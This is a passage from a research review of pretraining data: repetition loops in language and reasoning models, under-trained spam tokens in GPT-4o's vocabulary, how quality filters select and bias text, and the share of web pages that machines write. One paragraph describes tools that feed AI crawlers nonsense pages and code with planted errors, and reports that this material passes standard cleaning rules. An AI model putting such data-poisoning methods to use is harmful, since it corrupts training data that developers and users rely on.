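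Larger models behave the same way. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the effect in Meta's OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and a single repeated token was enough to start it. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports something similar in models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

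### Does repetitive training text cause loops?

One explanation is that models learn to repeat themselves from text that repeats itself. The main evidence comes from Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, who worked mostly with GPT-2, a small model design from 2019. They measured how repetitive a passage is by its word pairs:

rep-2 = 1 − (number of different word pairs) / (total number of word pairs)

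"The kettle and the kettle lid" has five word pairs, four of them different, so its rep-2 is 20%.

The team sorted the passages in each of five datasets by this measure, divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a model on each part. Models trained on the more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, and their output contained more than ten times as much repetition as their training text.

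Repetitive passages may differ from others in subject and style too, so sorting alone cannot show that repetition is the cause. For a second test, the team trained on complete datasets but interfered with attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier words. During training, they hid about 60% of the repeated word sequences from it, so the model could not rely on them to predict what came next. For comparison, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen words hidden. These are the results for Wikipedia text:

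| | Repeated word pairs (rep-2) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | |

Perplexity is another way to express held-out loss, and lower is better. The rise from 22.0 to 28.3 means loss increased by about 0.25 per token, which is large. Copying from earlier in a text is often correct, since an article about generals, for example, is likely to use the word "generals" again. When the team hid earlier mentions of words related to a passage's theme, an ordinary model was clearly worse at predicting the later mentions.

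Li and colleagues measured repetition within a passage, which remains after duplicate copies of a page are removed from the dataset. Heuristic filters that limit repeated lines within a page remove the worst cases, but not the repeated words in ordinary prose.

The team also found that repetition in the OPT models fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, then only slowly, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Post-training made more difference. Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a rep-2 of 47.8% before post-training. Training it on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition cut this to 15.1%, while training it instead on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia raised it to 54.1%. The two sets also differ in content, so repetition may not account for the whole gap.

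### Copying circuits in the trained network

The other explanation is that loops come from the network's induction heads. These components copy from earlier in the text, so after "I love oranges. I love" they would produce "oranges". Each further copy gives them another matching example.

The two explanations are compatible, because a model presumably develops copying circuits when copying helps it predict its training text. Li and colleagues' second test is consistent with both, since hiding repeated words prevents the model from learning the repetition and also removes the practice that would build the circuits.

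Duplicated pages may have a different effect from repetition within a page. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating part of a dataset many times weakens induction heads, so duplicated pages could make a model less likely to copy from its context. This is an inference, since their experiment did not measure loops.

Training data alone does not seem to determine which models get stuck. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models with a very simple procedure. It starts from two random tokens, takes the model's most probable next token, discards everything except the last two tokens, and continues. Some runs reach a token that the model then repeats forever. Vera Zúñiga counted how many of 96 starts ended this way. Four small models trained on the same dataset, The Pile, gave very different results:

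| Model | Parameters | Starts that ended in one endlessly repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% |

The pattern was the same across model sizes in both Pythia and GPT-Neo. Runs in both families usually reached a line break, but Pythia then repeated line breaks indefinitely, while GPT-Neo went on to produce something else.

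Pythia's developers also released a version trained on a deduplicated copy of The Pile. At 410 million parameters, 43% of its starts ended in a repeated token, compared with 46% for the original. This is weak evidence that duplicates don't matter, because the deduplicated dataset was smaller and the developers went through it about one and a half times to match the original's amount of training, which brought repeats back in. Deduplication also removes copied pages, whereas Li and colleagues' explanation is about repetition within a passage.

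The procedure is far from normal use because models see only the last two tokens. When Vera Zúñiga let them see the last 16, endless repeats of a single token disappeared in four of six models. A prompt of only nine tokens could also change how a model behaved. The model families differ in design, training settings and data order, so the census cannot be used to identify what made Pythia different. Vera Zúñiga says that a comparison of finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training.

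### Loops in reasoning models

Several ordinary chat models now loop very little, but looping is a serious problem again in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They counted a response as a loop if it contained the same long sequence at least 20 times.

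With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3, looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it learned from, looped in only 4%. If OpenThinker3 had learned QwQ-32B's behaviour perfectly, it would have looped just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping. OpenThinker3 also looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems, compared with 13% for easy ones.

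Imperfect learning can lead to loops. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact the other 30%. The student recognizes the restatement easily but cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones, so it splits the 70% evenly among the five and gives each 14%. Restating the fact is now the most probable choice, at 30%, so greedy decoding always picks it.

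Pipis and colleagues produced such loops in small models by training them to find paths through a network of points, using the same percentages. Looping almost disappeared when they made the paths shorter and easier to learn. They found that loops also arose when several next steps were equally good, because the model was slightly more likely to pick one of them, usually the same one each time it returned to that point.

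In one experiment, the team replaced 0.1% of the training examples with examples that looped endlessly. This hardly affected the start of a response, but once the model had begun to loop, it became nearly certain to continue. Without those examples, its chance of continuing stayed about the same. The team suggests that a few pretraining documents with heavily repeated text could have the same effect on real models, but did not test this. They later corrected an error in how these small models had been trained and ran them again. The main conclusions held, although the strength of this effect changed in one version of the task.

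In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long divisions, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model looped on 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading commercial models of 2025, looped on about 5% with reasoning switched on, and on none of the problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition.

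All kinds of models repeated digits endlessly, but loops of whole statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. The statement loops usually began when the model reached a dead end and kept starting again with "But" or "Wait". It restated the same ideas in different words before repeating itself exactly.

Duan and colleagues found no clear link between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues, using different problems and settings, found that larger models looped less. Both teams found that sampling more randomly reduces loops but doesn't remove their cause. In Pipis and colleagues' tests, the small models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher model.

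### How spam earns its own token

Odd tokens come from the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Most modern tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text:

- The program splits the sample into words, and the words into single bytes. In plain English text, one byte is one character.
- It counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs.
- It merges the most frequent pair into a new token and adds this to the vocabulary.
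- It counts again and continues until the vocabulary has the planned size.

Suppose the sample contains "casino" 900 times, "cast" 400 times, "sin" 300 times, "gas" 100 times and "rhino" 50 times. The first five merges are:

| Pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|
| a + s | 1,400 | as |
| c + as | 1,300 | cas |
| i + n | 1,250 | in |
| in + o | 950 | ino |
| cas + ino | 900 | casino |

The word "casino" gets the same count in a tokenizer's training sample whether 900 different pages mention it once each or one advertisement that mentions it once is copied 900 times. Strings from mass-copied spam can therefore become tokens unless the developer cleans the sample first.

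Chinese is especially vulnerable because it has no spaces between words. The program cuts an English slogan into words before merging, but it can merge a whole Chinese slogan into one token. GPT-4o's vocabulary has a single token for a ten-character phrase that means "WeChat official account: win the lottery every day".

The developer fixes the vocabulary before pretraining starts. If filters then remove the gambling pages from the training data, the token almost never appears during training. Each token has its own embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. These numbers start out random, and the model learns useful values for them only from text that contains the token. An under-trained token therefore gives the model little or no information. The tokenizer still uses it whenever someone types the phrase, instead of splitting the phrase into shorter tokens that the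 model has learned.

Tokens left over from earlier merges can be under-trained even without filtering, when the model trains on exactly the same text as the tokenizer. In the example, the tokenizer turns every "casino" into a single token, so "ino" occurs on its own only in "rhino".

### SolidGoldMagikarp and the search for under-trained tokens

The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2023, the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked OpenAI models to repeat it, and the models answered "distribute" instead. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) credits them with the usual explanation, that such strings were common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model.

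In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo automated the search for under-trained tokens by looking for tokens whose embeddings resemble those of tokens known to be unused. *MUTANT* (2025) applied this idea by adding dummy tokens that never occurred in the training text, averaging their embeddings, and looking for real tokens close to the average. It also found far fewer under-trained tokens when the last tenth of the vocabulary consisted of multi-word phrases instead of increasingly rare pieces of words.

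Heavy repetition in one source can produce under-trained tokens even without spam. *From Where Words Come* (2026) used Land and Bartolo's tool on models that write code. In StarCoder2, 44% of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them. The paper attributes many such tokens to tokenizers that fit too closely to a few large code collections.

### Gambling and pornography in GPT-4o's vocabulary

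Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had a team of experts label the more than 1,600 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that contain more than two Chinese characters. Gambling accounted for 27.7% of these tokens, adult content for 13.2%, and sources such as unofficial game servers and video sites for another 5.7%. The team calls all three groups polluted, for a total of 46.6%.

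Other vocabularies had far fewer polluted tokens. Based on a language model's labels, the share was 5.8% for Llama 3 (which has only about 100 long Chinese tokens), 1.0% for Qwen 2 to Qwen 3, and 0.2% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4's vocabulary had none. Zhang and colleagues think this may point to cleaner text, but GPT-4's vocabulary is also half the size of GPT-4o's, which leaves less room for long phrases.

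GPT-4o could repeat 96% of ordinary Chinese tokens when asked, but only 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which uses the older vocabulary, repeated every token of both kinds.

In *Problematic Tokens*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the tokens themselves were the problem. They asked GPT-4o to write a sentence using each of 166 Chinese tokens of different lengths, and only 45% of the sentences contained the requested phrase. When asked to use the lottery slogan, for example, GPT-4o wrote a sentence about learning new vocabulary. The success rate rose to 84% when the researchers first split the phrases into shorter words, so GPT-4o could handle most of the words but often failed on the merged tokens.

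OpenAI may not have filtered the spam out before training. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT models often answer one polluted token with another, which suggests that the tokens appeared together in the training data. They also found a news page in mC4, the multilingual version of C4, with a normal article in the middle and gambling phrases at the top and bottom. One phrase appeared 67 times. They think these tokens appeared in long runs of spam during pretraining but not in later training. A token can therefore be frequent in the training data without the model learning a useful meaning for it.

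The team also used a token's position in the vocabulary to estimate how common its source pages were. They estimated that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. But the vocabulary reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model, and OpenAI has not released either.

### Have newer vocabularies changed?

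OpenAI kept the polluted vocabulary for several generations of models. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 and the open gpt-oss models still used it in August 2025.

Gambling slogans began to appear in answers to people who had not asked about gambling. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, traces the first cases to January 2026, when developers saw them in messages and code from GPT-5.3. On July 25, OpenAI's support staff said that the company knew of the problem and expected a future model update to fix it. From August, fragments of gambling and pornographic advertisements also appeared in the titles that ChatGPT gives to conversations.

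The outlet names the spam tokens in the vocabulary as one likely source, but Pinheiro (2026) points out in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* that nobody has established a common cause. Producing a spam token unprompted may also be a different fault from misreading one, and Zhang and colleagues tested only misreading.

Odd tokens are still common in models with public parameters, if the term is defined broadly. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one of these tests on between 12% and 20% of the tokens. Many of these tokens are probably not under-trained, since a model can use a word correctly without being able to count its letters.

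The team's repair works much like Yang and colleagues' test. It replaces a failing token with other tokens that spell the same text, chosen by trial for each case, and it fixed 85% of the failures. Undoing the last merge fixed only 38% to 44% in the three models where the team tried it. In one example, a model misidentified "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described an icon library after a space was added.

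Changing the vocabulary is harder. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merges that produced failing tokens, they also broke longer tokens built from the same pieces. For example, without the faulty token "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure", which had worked well. Neither this study nor Zhang and colleagues' count shows whether OpenAI replaced its vocabulary for GPT-6.

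### Do template phrases turn up in model output?

Cookie notices and subscription boxes appear on so many pages that a model could plausibly insert one where it doesn't belong, but documented cases are hard to interpret. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, studied 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news sites in a pro-Russian influence campaign. They found 42 cases of stray English, including the line "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email". They suggest that the model may have fallen back on templates from its pretraining, but they did not test this.

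The line could also have come from the pages the model was rewriting. One published article still contained the model's checklist of its instructions, and the first item was to extract the article from the source. The operators therefore seem to have given the model more than the article text, perhaps whole pages with their subscription boxes. Alternatively, the fake sites' own templates could have added the line after the model had finished. Telling which explanation is right would require the original prompt and the model's unedited output.

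## What do quality filters select, and does junk text hurt?

Developers filter web pages to separate useful text from junk. Filters that need little compute select pages by form, style and topic, because they can't check whether a page is true or well argued. When training compute is limited, filtered text usually produces better models. In small-scale experiments, however, unfiltered text has produced better models when the models were larger and trained for a long time. These results are for held-out loss and benchmark scores, so they can't show whether filtering makes a model more honest or changes its values.

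### Rules about form

Heuristic filters use so little compute that they can run on billions of pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) lists the main ones used to prepare Olmo 3's web data. They include blocklists of web addresses and limits on page length, word length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words. A page must also have an estimated probability above 0.65 of being in English and contain at least two stopwords.

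Repetition filters split a page into lines, paragraphs and short word sequences, and measure what share of each is duplicated. Suppose the limit for lines is 30%. If a category page on the kettle shop's site has 20 lines and eight of them read "Add to basket", seven are repeats. That is 35% of the lines, so the page fails. A page of song lyrics with a long chorus can fail in the same way.

Stopword rules catch pages made up of part numbers, tags or search keywords, since such text rarely contains "the" or "of". They also reject some short but ordinary sentences, as happened to the kettle page. Address blocklists remove whole sites, such as known spam sites. Word blocklists remove any page that contains a listed word, whatever the context, so they also discard ordinary writing by some groups and on some topics. C4 also drops individual lines that do not end in a punctuation mark (Busa-Fekete,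 Zimmert and colleagues, 2026, *TBDFILTERING*).

None of these rules depends on what the text means. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested how much deliberately bad text gets past them. Some website owners serve AI companies' crawlers an endless maze of nonsense pages that wastes the crawlers' time, or fluent text and code with planted errors. Three people checked 164 code samples from one service that supplies such code and found defects in 66.5%. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the cleaning rules used for StarCoder2, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source files from GitHub. For nonsense text from a crawler maze, a small punctuation change raised the share that survived cleaning from 16.4% to 91.9%.

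The web still contains very few documents from these tools. Zhang and colleagues found 564 different ones in six monthly Common Crawl crawls from 2026, and one page from an earlier crawl in FineWeb.

### Classifiers trained on chosen examples

A quality classifier learns from examples instead of fixed rules. DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a fast program that sorts texts into classes by their words. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another web dataset, DCLM's good examples were instructions and answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and high-scoring posts from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) adds that language models generated the instruction data. The bad examples were simply pages from the crawl, so they must have included some good pages.

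*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which predicts how educational a page is. A large model, Llama 3 70B, rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion a page met. A model with 110 million parameters then learned to predict the ratings, because running the large model on the whole crawl would cost too much. The small model can take in only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. The usual cutoff is a score of 3.

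Llama 3.1 70B's ratings may be too high. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages by the same criteria, the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. But the sample came from pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewording, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

The two definitions of quality lead to similar benchmark results. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) built multilingual versions of both classifiers and found only modest differences between models trained on the text each one selected.

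Models with similar scores can still write differently. *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a language model to recognize which dataset a passage came from. The model was right 74.8% of the time for C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, compared with 33.3% for guessing, although all three datasets come from Common Crawl and went through similar cleaning. The differences carried over into text written by models trained on DCLM, RefinedWeb or FineWeb-Edu, and a classifier could tell with 89% accuracy which of the three a model had been trained on from a passage it generated.

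### Why the most typical good page doesn't win

It seems natural to assume that a classifier picks the crawl pages most like its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that it does something else. The classifier learns to distinguish good examples from crawl pages. If it does this perfectly, and trains on equal numbers of both, a page's score depends only on this ratio:

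r = (probability of the page among the good examples) / (probability of the page in the crawl)

score = r / (1 + r)

For example, one kind of page might explain why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and another might recommend a kettle to buy.

| Kind of page | Per million good examples | Per million crawl pages | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling explained | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.95 |
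| Buying advice | 100 | 50 | 2 | 0.67 |

Buying advice is five times as common as the explanation among the good examples, but the explanation scores higher because it is so rare in the crawl.

The filter then keeps every page above a cutoff, in whatever proportions the crawl contains them. With a cutoff at a ratio of 1.5, it keeps both kinds of page, and buying advice outnumbers explanations by 50 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 among the good examples. With a cutoff at 10, it removes all the buying advice.

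### Filtering as avoidance

Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training models with 350 million parameters on text selected from RedPajama-V2, a large web dataset. They used several sets of good examples and varied how much of the crawl they kept. They always had enough text to train without repetition.

Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for every set of good examples except the ARC-Easy questions themselves, loss on the examples fell at first and then rose as filtering became stricter. With two of the sets, some models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered dataset. If stricter filtering had raised accuracy by collecting text similar to the good examples, the models should have become steadily better at predicting them.

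To find out why, the team ranked one set of good examples by the classifier's score and divided it into tenths. As filtering became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth, which contains the good examples that most resemble the crawl. The classifier therefore selects against typical crawl text, even when the good examples include text like it. This seems to help on benchmarks because the top tenth was also closest to the ARC-Easy questions.

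A method that is designed to match the good examples gave the opposite pattern. It selects crawl pages so that their mix of topics resembles that of the good set. When the good set was OpenOrca, a collection of machine-written answers, models trained on its selection predicted OpenOrca better but scored lower on ARC-Easy. They scored higher on ARC-Easy only when the good set was the ARC-Easy questions.

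The team also reports that filtered text can train a better model than the good examples used to build the filter. Curated sets are too small to train on, so the team made a large set of good examples by taking the top 20% of the crawl as ranked by an OpenOrca classifier. They then trained a new classifier with these as its good examples and kept the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on the 20% selection reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the 1% selection reached 53.8%. Because the good examples were also filtered web text, the experiment partly compares a loose filter with a strict one. It does not show that filtered web pages are better training data than carefully edited writing.

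Classifiers can also learn irrelevant features, such as length. The classifier was trained with OpenOrca texts as good examples and crawl pages as bad ones. Because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical crawl pages, it gave short pages higher scores. Requiring longer good examples did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the team matched the good and bad examples by length.

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test of quality. Dataset A is better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's text better than a model trained on B does. A dataset can pass this test only because training is imperfect, so cleaner text makes general patterns easier to learn. The team created datasets with different shares of documents in scrambled order, and the cleaner ones mostly passed the test, but text ranked by a quality classifier did not. The classifier's scores seem to reflect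 style and topic more than general quality, and the team thinks classifiers are mainly useful for removing bad text, not for finding a small set of excellent pages.

### What filtering gains on a fixed budget

Busa-Fekete and colleagues at Google measured how much filtering helps when every model trains on the same amount of text. They trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, one billion and four billion parameters on 172 billion tokens from C4, The Pile or FineWeb. For the baseline, they drew the text at random.

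Their own filter first groups passages by meaning. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rates up to 100 passages from each group. The filter keeps the whole group if the ratings are high enough and discards it if they are low enough. Otherwise it splits the group into smaller ones and repeats the process. The language model rates less than 10% of the text.

Filtering this way improved average scores on eight benchmarks by 1% to 5%. These are relative gains, so a 2% improvement would raise a score of 50 to 51. The gains were uneven, as these averages over all model sizes and datasets show:

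| Benchmark | Google's filter, general instructions | FineWeb-Edu classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | +10.3% | +11.0% |
| Open-book science questions | +10.7% | +1.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | +3.8% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | +1.5% | −0.6% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | +1.9% | −0.5% |

Nearly all of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's gain came from ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. A filter that selects educational pages should help most with such questions, so an average over benchmarks depends heavily on which ones the researchers include. The two columns do not show which method is better, because different language models supplied the ratings. Both comparisons also start from partly cleaned datasets, so they leave out the effect of the earlier cleaning.

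The benefit of filtering can reverse with more training. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found this in models that match images with captions. A popular filter kept 10% of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. At 128 million training examples, including repeats, models trained on the filtered data led by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million examples, models trained on the unfiltered data were ahead. By then, training had repeated each filtered pair more than 30 times, and further repeats added little.

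### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues found a similar reversal in language models. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's raw pool and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter, the stopword rule, kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM pipeline, kept 2.1%. They trained models with 15 million to one billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as often as necessary, to find the lowest loss achievable with each.

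The loss was measured on held-out text from C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are filtered, and from Cosmopedia, which is machine-written. This choice of test text should have favoured the filtered versions.

When little compute was used for training, the unfiltered text gave the worst models. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on the four more loosely filtered versions. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five filtered versions, and it did so earlier in larger models. The one-billion-parameter model reached its lowest loss on unfiltered text, and this was the lowest loss of any model. Three easy benchmarks showed roughly the same trends with more noise.

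One objection is that the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, far too few for a model with a billion parameters, so the team repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM text. The unfiltered sample still gave better results once the models were large enough and had trained for long enough, although it was still almost seven times the size of the filtered one.

The unfiltered sample contains every page the filters kept as well as those they removed, so the result does not mean that a junk page teaches as much as a good one. Once a model has learned most of what it can from the best pages, it gains more from new pages of lower quality than from seeing the best pages again.

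### Random strings and shuffled words

The crawl pages that filters remove still contain plenty of useful text. To test worse material, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of artificial junk to the sample. For one, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the other, they took additional crawl pages and shuffled the words in each.

Both kinds harmed the smallest model. The harm from random strings shrank as models grew, and a small amount, equal to 20% of the original sample, seemed to help slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings may have limited overfitting, or that they resembled real text, with short words separated by spaces.

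Adding shuffled pages generally improved the larger models. After about 11 billion training tokens, 330-million-parameter models trained on the original sample plus as much as several times that amount of shuffled text had a lower loss than a model trained on the sample alone. The exception was the model given eight times as much shuffled text as original text, which left only about a tenth of its documents intact. Its loss was still higher when training ended, though it was falling. Shuffled pages carry some information because they show which words occur together. For example, a scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still links "France" with "Paris".

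The benefit depended on the model being able to recognize shuffled text. It disappeared at the first token of a document, where there is no earlier text to show whether the words are in order.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose a network has room for *r* separate patterns, and the training text contains ρ of them. Failing to learn pattern *j* adds σⱼ² to the error, and the patterns are numbered from the most costly to the least. The best possible network learns the first *r* patterns, which leaves this error:

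error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ρ + unavoidable noise

For example, suppose two useful patterns have values of 9 and 1, and a junk pattern has a value of 4. A network with room for two patterns learns the 9 and the 4, so the junk displaces a useful pattern. If a filter removes the junk, the network learns both useful patterns. A network with room for three patterns learns all three, so the junk does no harm. The argument assumes that useful and junk inputs are completely separable, which is only partly true of web pages. It also does not cover false statements in otherwise normal text, which the team expects would teach false facts to large models too.

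### How much computing would the whole crawl need?

Developers who train on trillions of tokens are still far from the point where unfiltered text would outperform filtered text. Mohri and colleagues estimated that point by repeating the experiment with samples of up to ten billion tokens and models of up to seven billion parameters. In these runs, they compared unfiltered text only with text that had passed all the heuristic rules, not with text from the full DCLM pipeline.

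Larger samples delayed the crossover. For a model with one billion parameters, unfiltered text became the better training data after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over two billion, and ten passes over ten billion. With the ten-billion-token sample, bigger models needed fewer passes to reach the crossover, and an 80-million-parameter model was never projected to reach it.

Extending these trends to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens gave an estimate of about 10^30 arithmetic operations. The team calculated this twice, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes over the pool. The two totals agree but imply very different models. At six operations per parameter per token, 600 tokens per parameter implies about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes, while four passes implies about 170 trillion parameters.

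For comparison, the team cites an estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 2,000 times less, and a forecast that they will reach 10^29 by 2030. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the experiments, so the estimate for the full pool is a long extrapolation.

The full crawl contains a great many duplicates, but a random sample of 670 million tokens contains few, so experiments on small samples miss this problem. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their conclusion, but Hernandez and colleagues and Chudnovsky and colleagues found that uneven repetition does damage, which is a reason for doubt. A developer could also drop the quality filters and still remove duplicates, but these experiments did not test that at scale.

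The results for and against filtering are consistent once we account for the supply of good text. A developer training on one trillion tokens does best to choose good ones, because a model learns more per token from better pages and none need repeating. When the training budget exceeds what the filter leaves, the developer has to repeat good pages or add worse ones. Repeating works well at first, which is why Fang and colleagues got better results from several passes over DCLM than from one pass over a more loosely filtered dataset. At still larger budgets, the looser dataset gives better results, but only if the model is large enough.

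This may also explain why Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in the best filter strictness across computing budgets. They excluded repetition from their experiments, so strict filtering never left them short of text.

### How many pages do machines write?

DCLM's pool ends before 2023, when few web pages came from language models. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share of pages that come from language models at about 24% for August 2026. They found that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

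About four fifths of the increase came from sites, such as those of small businesses and local organizations, that have few links from well-connected sites. Among the most central sites, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text, compared with 27.5% among the least central. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study by the Pew Research Center, report a much lower figure. Only 10% of English pages in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. Both studies sampled Common Crawl, and both found the same order among types of site:

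| Web address | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 samples |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | about 10% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | about 1% |
| .gov | 5.8% | about 1% |

Both studies use the Open Pangram detector but treat its output differently. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues add a second detector for English and correct for missed pages and false alarms, using test sets of known origin and crawls from before 2022. They also leave out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, on which detectors work poorly. These choices probably explain some of the gap, but neither study measures how much each one contributes. The table's columns also differ in language, since the Pew sample is English only.

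Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The overall share is lower because it includes older pages. The post-release figure covers only pages with a publication date, which make up 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology. In dated pages from after the release, constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as frequent in 2026 as in early 2023.

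### Do classifiers favour machine-written text?

Neither of the two web surveys measured the share of machine-written pages in a crawl both before and after quality filtering, so the evidence is indirect.

There is reason to expect these filters to favor machine-written text, since some of DCLM's good examples are machine-written and FineWeb-Edu's classifier is trained to reproduce a language model's ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that machine rewriting raises scores. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two NVIDIA classifiers trained on different models' ratings.

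| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages lifted over the cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | about 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The increase appeared in all 26 subject areas that the researchers checked with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. But the machine rewriting also gave the pages an encyclopedic style and probably removed menus and clumsy formatting, so some may have become better training text. Without a comparison in which people rewrite the pages in the same style, the experiment cannot separate the effect of machine authorship from the effect of tidy, encyclopedic prose.

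Other features of machine-written pages probably make filters more likely to reject them. Many are on small commercial sites, and a classifier for educational content would reject a lot of marketing text, whoever wrote it. Filtering could therefore lower the overall share of machine-written pages while still favoring them over human-written pages on the same topic.

It is also unknown whether unfiltered text would still outperform filtered text if language models wrote a quarter of the pages. Mohri and colleagues expect the share of such text to keep rising and say its effect on their result is unclear.

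## Whose writing and which topics do filters remove?

Filters remove some groups' writing far more often than others'. Word blocklists remove ordinary pages about sexuality and writing in dialects where the listed words are common. Language identification can reject English pages that contain many foreign names or a second language. Quality classifiers favour pages that resemble news, encyclopedias and books. Most of the evidence comes from counting what filters remove from datasets, and few experiments test whether removing this text changes the trained model.

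### What did C4's blocklist remove?

C4's developers dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, such as "porn" and "sex". The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's suggestions. To measure its effect, Dodge, Sap and colleagues built a version of C4 without this filter (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021). The blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), which contained 21% of the tokens. On average, the removed pages were more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

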